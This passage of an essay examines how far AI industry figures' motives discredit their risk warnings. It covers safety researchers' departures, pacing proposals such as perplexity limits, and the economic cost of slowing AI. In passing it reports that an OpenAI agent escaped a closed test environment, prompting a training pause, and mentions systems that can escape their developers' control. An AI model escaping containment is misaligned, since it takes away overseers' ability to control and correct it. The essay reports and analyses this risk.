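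The survey is weaker evidence for the size of the risk. In the same group's survey a year earlier, 38% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Academics have a financial interest too, since fear of AI brings grants to people who study its safety. Comparing the answers of company employees and academics would directly test whether economic interest affects them, but Alexander doesn't quote separate figures for the two groups.

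In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 US-listed companies filed with the securities regulator. The share mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Most of these mentions concerned lawsuits and competition, and many were generic. Nvidia warns in its own annual reports that problems with the responsible use of AI could damage its reputation and expose it to liability.

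Executives have an incentive to emphasize risks in filings and play them down on television. US law gives companies some protection from shareholders' lawsuits if their forecasts come with meaningful warnings, so lawyers list as many risks as they can. These warnings concern harm to the company, so a filing that omits human extinction doesn't show whether the directors consider it a risk. Because the danger is the same for every audience, researchers could learn more by comparing what the same executive tells investors, legislators and journalists in the same month.

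### Resignations and dismissals

The departures of autumn 2026 received so much attention because people who leave AI companies have less reason to protect them. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that two former Anthropic safety researchers went public days before Amodei's essay. One of them, Coxon, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

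Coxon's former colleague Hubinger didn't dispute his main point. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk and his judgement that current models pose a low risk. Amodei's essay conceded that the industry had to slow down but defended Anthropic's decision to build the technology. So Coxon and those who stayed disagree less about the danger than about whether a careful company reduces it by taking part in AI development.

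David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.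 Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and whether OpenAI has responded the same way to similar breaches that didn't involve safety. Either way, employees who see three safety researchers lose their jobs after a dispute over contact with an evaluator will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

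Resignations are good evidence of sincerity, because people who resign give up money, but they don't show how common a belief is. Worried employees are the most likely to leave and to speak out when they do, while those who think the risk is small have no reason to say so. However, in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and most of them presumably still had jobs and shares to lose.

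### Why a motive does not make a statement false

A claim about AI is true or false whoever makes it. If Huang denied the danger only for money, AI could still be safe, and if Amodei exaggerated it to impress investors, AI could still be dangerous. What a motive changes is how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

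Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, so the odds that it is safe are 9 to 1. She thinks Huang would call it safe 95% of the time if it were, and 85% of the time if it weren't, because of his interests. After she hears him call it safe, the odds are 9 × 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 10 to 1, and the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 9%. His statement barely changes her estimate, but she would be wrong to treat his motive as a refutation and conclude that AI is more dangerous because he denied it.

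By the same reasoning, Amodei's warnings since 2013 show that he is sincere but are little evidence about the models of 2026, because he would have warned about AI however they turned out. His change of mind is more informative. He wrote in September that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, but that AI's growing ability to build better AI and the incident with OpenAI's agents had recently convinced him otherwise. Statements against the speaker's interest are also informative. US courts sometimes accept them from witnesses who can't appear, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Huang's remark that a company out of control should pause is therefore stronger evidence than his figure of zero.

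Tobacco research shows how badly industry ties can distort expert opinion. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of those whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the rest. The proof that passive smoking causes disease came from studies of people who lived with smokers, but this comparison gave readers a good reason to stop relying on the industry's reviewers and look at those studies.

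A speaker's motives matter most when the audience can't check the claim and the speaker controls the evidence. Anyone can examine Huang's argument about farm work and jobs, so his motive for making it hardly matters. His claim that catastrophe is impossible and Amodei's claim that a swarm could take over the internet within a year are harder to check, because both depend on how unreleased models behave. The labs hold that information, and Nvidia has little of it. METR investigated the OpenAI incident, so readers needn't rely on either chief executive's account of it. Evidence like METR's stays independent only if evaluators can get it without the company's approval and employees can talk to them safely, which is why the dispute over Korbak's dismissal matters beyond OpenAI.

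## Whether the economy's dependence is a reason not to slow AI

A government that believed the warnings about AI might still decline to act on them for fear of causing a recession. Politicians who argue this way have to show that slowing AI would cost the economy too much, but they don't have to dispute what Amodei or Coxon say about the danger.

### The argument and its best-known version

The best-known version of this argument is David Sacks's post on X of 24 November 2025 about AI accounting for half of GDP growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote. "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers thought he was preparing the ground for a bailout. The next day he said he was puzzled by that reading, opposed a bailout and didn't think anyone needed one, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025).

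Sacks went further in May 2026, two months after he stepped down as Trump's adviser on AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had made up 75% of growth in the first quarter. That percentage is close to the estimates that don't subtract imports, and about twice the Federal Reserve economists' figure. Even if it were right, the economy would still have grown at about 0.5% without AI, since BEA's estimate for the quarter was then 2%. Sacks had also switched from AI spending to AI progress, and either can change without the other.

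A careful advocate could make a better case against slowing AI. Rising AI investment and share prices account for up to one percentage point of the past year's 2.3% growth. Companies buy chips because they expect better models, so if they believed a limit on better models was coming, they could cut orders before any law took effect. Little else is growing fast enough to make up for the loss. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics as saying that private investment was "rising only due to AI-related spending". With inflation near 4%, the Federal Reserve might also be slow to cut interest rates. On this view, slowing AI would almost certainly put people out of work soon, while the disaster it is meant to prevent may never happen.

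The economic argument against slowing AI holds only if slowing it would mean buying fewer chips. That depends on what people propose to slow, because the same chips also run finished models for customers.

### What people have proposed

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems develop, without stopping AI altogether. The employees who signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Building these tools would not reduce Nvidia's sales.

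The signatories wanted government help because no lab can easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by pushing ahead, whether or not its rivals slow down, so they all race even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

Amodei's plan of 30 November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes its five parts. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, much as supervisors do in large banks. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to build the next one. Amodei suggests 60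 to 90 days. Companies also could not train or deploy a model that passed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January at the earliest. Neither step leaves chips idle, since the company can use them to serve customers or run safety experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing between uses, and says the company would expect this division and the report's other measures to shift if labs coordinated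 on pacing.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen them as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

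Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came first, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a floor that labs agree not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

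In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks such as writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

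A perplexity limit would only partly slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with the same perplexity still gain capability about 52% as fast as the leading open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Leading labs' private models may behave differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would be good but weaker than other pacing proposals, partly because labs could game it. For example, they point out that a lab could build a very capable model that gave every word containing a Z a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite.

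This weakness is reassuring for Nvidia. A lab that reached the limit would probably move its chips to reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning for customers, and keep buying more, because both uses need a lot of chips.

On 12 November, four groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They are suing under California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful, including AI that improves itself and systems that can escape their developers' control. A day after the filing, no court had ruled. In a separate suit, other plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of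 illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Likely effect on chip purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | None |
| Amodei's 60 to 90-day wait | Using a much stronger model to build the next | Very small |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training and deploying models without matching safeguards | Small if labs soon meet the conditions, large if they are stuck for a year |
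| Altman and Brockman's limits, measured by perplexity | Mainly pretraining | Small, because labs would use the chips elsewhere |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | New models at five companies | The largest of these |

OpenAI's recent pause is a rough test of whether slowing AI would reduce demand for chips. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". Yet in October the hyperscalers' spending forecasts were still above their January level, and Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $111 billion over the quarter. This is weak evidence that demand would withstand a wider slowdown, because companies order chips far ahead and only one lab paused.

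A longer freeze on training at every leading lab would matter more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and training. But the leading labs use only a minority of the world's AI computing. If they used 40% and put 60% of that into research and training, a freeze would free 24% of the world's capacity for other uses. Demand for finished models would absorb that capacity in about three months if it grew as fast as capacity has been growing. It might grow more slowly, though, since some customers are buying in anticipation of better models.

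### Three slowdowns in numbers

The three cases below use middle values from the earlier estimates. They assume that AI investment now adds 1 percentage point to annual growth before subtracting imports and 0.4 points after, and that gains in AI stocks add 0.3 points through household spending.

In a 90-day delay, investment and AI shares stop rising for 90 days after a much stronger model, then resume their former pace. This is pessimistic, because Amodei's wait wouldn't require anyone to stop buying chips. The economy loses a quarter of a year's contribution from their growth, or two thirds as much if the wait is 60 days.

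**A flat year.** Companies spend as much on AI as in the year before, and AI shares stop rising. The whole contribution disappears.

**A sharp fall** is the sudden stop worked out earlier. Hardware and data centre spending, now 2.5% of GDP, drops by a third, the stock market gains from AI disappear, and software spending stays flat. The economy loses the contribution AI spending was making to growth, then another 0.8% of GDP in investment (0.3% after subtracting imports) and about 1% in household spending.

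| Points of growth lost | Investment only, imports left in | Investment only, after imports | With wealth effect, imports left in | With wealth effect, after imports | Growth left, from 2.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90-day delay | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1% |
| Flat year | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| Sharp fall | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.3% |

The last column subtracts imports and includes the wealth effect. If Nvidia's profit counts fully as US output, growth in the flat year could be as much as half a percentage point lower. If other investment or lower interest rates offset some of the loss, growth would be higher in every row. The figure for the sharp fall leaves out trouble among lenders, which could turn weak growth into a recession.

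In the sharp fall, most of the harm to the economy comes from falling share prices. A market report on longportapp.cn cites unnamed analysts who think a 20% to 30% fall in the stock market could take 1 to 1.5 points off growth, which is close to the 1.3 points assumed here. A slowdown is therefore most dangerous if it frightens investors, and a limit that companies can plan around should frighten them less than a court order.

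The table supports Sacks's warning about a sudden collapse, but that warning isn't a good argument against a 90-day wait, which would reduce growth by less than BEA ordinarily revises its estimate of a quarter's growth.

### Weighing lost growth against a disaster

Losing growth for a year is a real cost, but it can't settle whether slowing AI is worthwhile without some estimate of what slowing would prevent. The least reduction in risk that would justify the cost, in money alone, is

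cost of slowing ÷ cost of the disaster

On the figures above, a 90-day delay would cost about $60 billion and a flat year about $230 billion. Amodei has warned that misbehaving agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, the delay would have to cut the chance of it by 20 percentage points to be worth the cost, and the flat year by 77. For a disaster that cost a year of US output, the thresholds would be about 0.2 and 0.7 points. They would be far lower if it also killed large numbers of people.

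Sceptics can fairly object to a flat one-year delay based on a hunch, because multiplying an enormous loss by a guessed probability will justify almost any sacrifice. Supporters face the harder question of whether a given limit reduces the risk at all. Lorica notes that Anthropic itself worries that labs could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. Delay would also harm patients if AI would have brought medical treatments sooner, which Amodei gives as a reason not to stop AI altogether.

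### Dependence as a reason to act early

If AI's weight in the economy is a reason not to slow it, that reason gets stronger each year that governments accept the argument. When AI investment is 2.5% of GDP, cutting it by a third reduces total investment by about 0.8% of GDP, before accounting for lower imports. At 5% of GDP, the same cut would reduce it by about 1.7%. Officials who think they may need to slow AI should want other sources of growth in place first. They could speed up housing permits and connect ordinary factories to the power grid sooner, which would help sectors that compete with data centres. Bank supervisors could also limit each lender's exposure to a few AI tenants.

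Levelling off gradually would also help, since other sectors need time to absorb the money and workers that data centres release. If the flat year's loss of 0.7 points were spread over three years, it would take a little over 0.2 points off growth in each. The counterargument is that the economy might come to depend less on building data centres if businesses earn enough from the finished ones, and that early restraint would delay this. There is little sign of those gains in the productivity figures so far.

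### Expecting a rescue

Moral hazard is the extra risk people take when they expect someone else to cover their losses. Suppose a lender thinks a cloud company has a 10% chance of defaulting in a given year, and that a default would lose the lender half its money. Its expected loss that year is $5 on every $100 lent. If the lender believes the government would cover half the loss, its expected loss falls to $2.50, and it can charge 2.5 percentage points less interest. On the $24 billion loan in the earlier example, the cloud company would save $600 million in the first year and have good reason to build more.

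On 6 November 2025, Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any lab that failed. That is believable for a single lab, but less so for Nvidia, which guarantees other companies' payments, or for several firms failing at once. When an official says the country can't afford a reversal, lenders have reason to doubt that he would allow one.

A government can also protect an industry without paying it, by delaying rules that might lower its share prices. Trump's help in bringing Huang back was another kind of protection, and investors noticed it. Such protection costs less than a bailout and doesn't need a vote in Congress, so it's the form of rescue AI companies can most reasonably expect.

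### Collapse without regulation

Leaving AI alone would not remove the risk of a crash. AI shares had fallen for weeks before Huang resigned, on worries about interest rates and the return on AI spending. A serious AI accident could do more damage than any planned limit. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019, and Boeing stopped making it in January 2020. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, estimated that the halt could take up to half a percentage point off US growth that year. By that estimate, halting production of one aircraft model could reduce growth by about as much as a year of flat AI investment would, after accounting for imports.

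Fear of regulation can also start a sell-off, as it did on 5 November, after the midterm elections. But investors don't treat every limit as bad news. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and postponed its next model, according to Parekh. Shareholders may have liked the prospect of a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals.

### Competition with China

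The most serious reply to all these objections is that China might not slow down. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a 14-day wait only 4% to 8%. A 90-day wait at every generation of models could use up the whole lead. The wait would reduce the lead by less if Chinese labs make much of their progress by copying American models, because they would then have less to copy.

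Amodei therefore combines pacing with tighter export controls and talks with Beijing. The White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far short of an agreed limit. Amodei's proposals also have little political support at home. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

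The argument about competition with China would be just as strong if AI added nothing to GDP, and it supports some kinds of restraint. A government worried about China has good reason to make labs guard their models against theft and to keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers, even though both measures cost American companies money.

### Banking before 2008

Britain's treatment of its banks shows what can happen when a government goes easy on an industry it depends on. By 2007, financial companies paid more than a tenth of British taxes. Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, told the City of London in June 2006 that he had been right to resist calls for a regulatory crackdown after the American accounting scandals. Adair Turner, who chaired the financial regulator from 2008, told Parliament in 2009 that the political pressure before the financial crisis had been for lighter regulation.

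The British economy then shrank by about 6%, and state support for the banks peaked at more than £1 trillion, mostly in guarantees. Restraining the banks beforehand would have cost much less. In 2010 an international group of central banks and regulators estimated that raising banks' minimum capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) by one percentage point of their risk-weighted assets would lower GDP by about 0.2% after four and a half years.

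Bankers faced the same dilemma as the AI labs. In his memoir *On the Brink* (2010), Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the financial crisis, recalls that Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, privately asked him in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks to take fewer risks. Amodei and Altman have made similar requests in public.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Banks borrow money that their lenders can withdraw overnight, and when they fail, sound businesses lose access to credit and payments. The hyperscalers have other profits, so an AI crash would probably do less damage than the 2008 crisis, although their growing debts narrow the difference. The harm from reckless banking was economic, so restraining banks protected growth in the long run. Amodei and the nonprofits mainly fear other harms, such as people losing control of AI or using it to make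 weapons, and these risks may not affect GDP until the harm occurs.

Supervisors in 2006 also had a tested measure they could tighten, because banks already reported their capital. AI has no equivalent yet, and the labs that favour limits did not publish their first competing figures for such a measure until November and December 2026.
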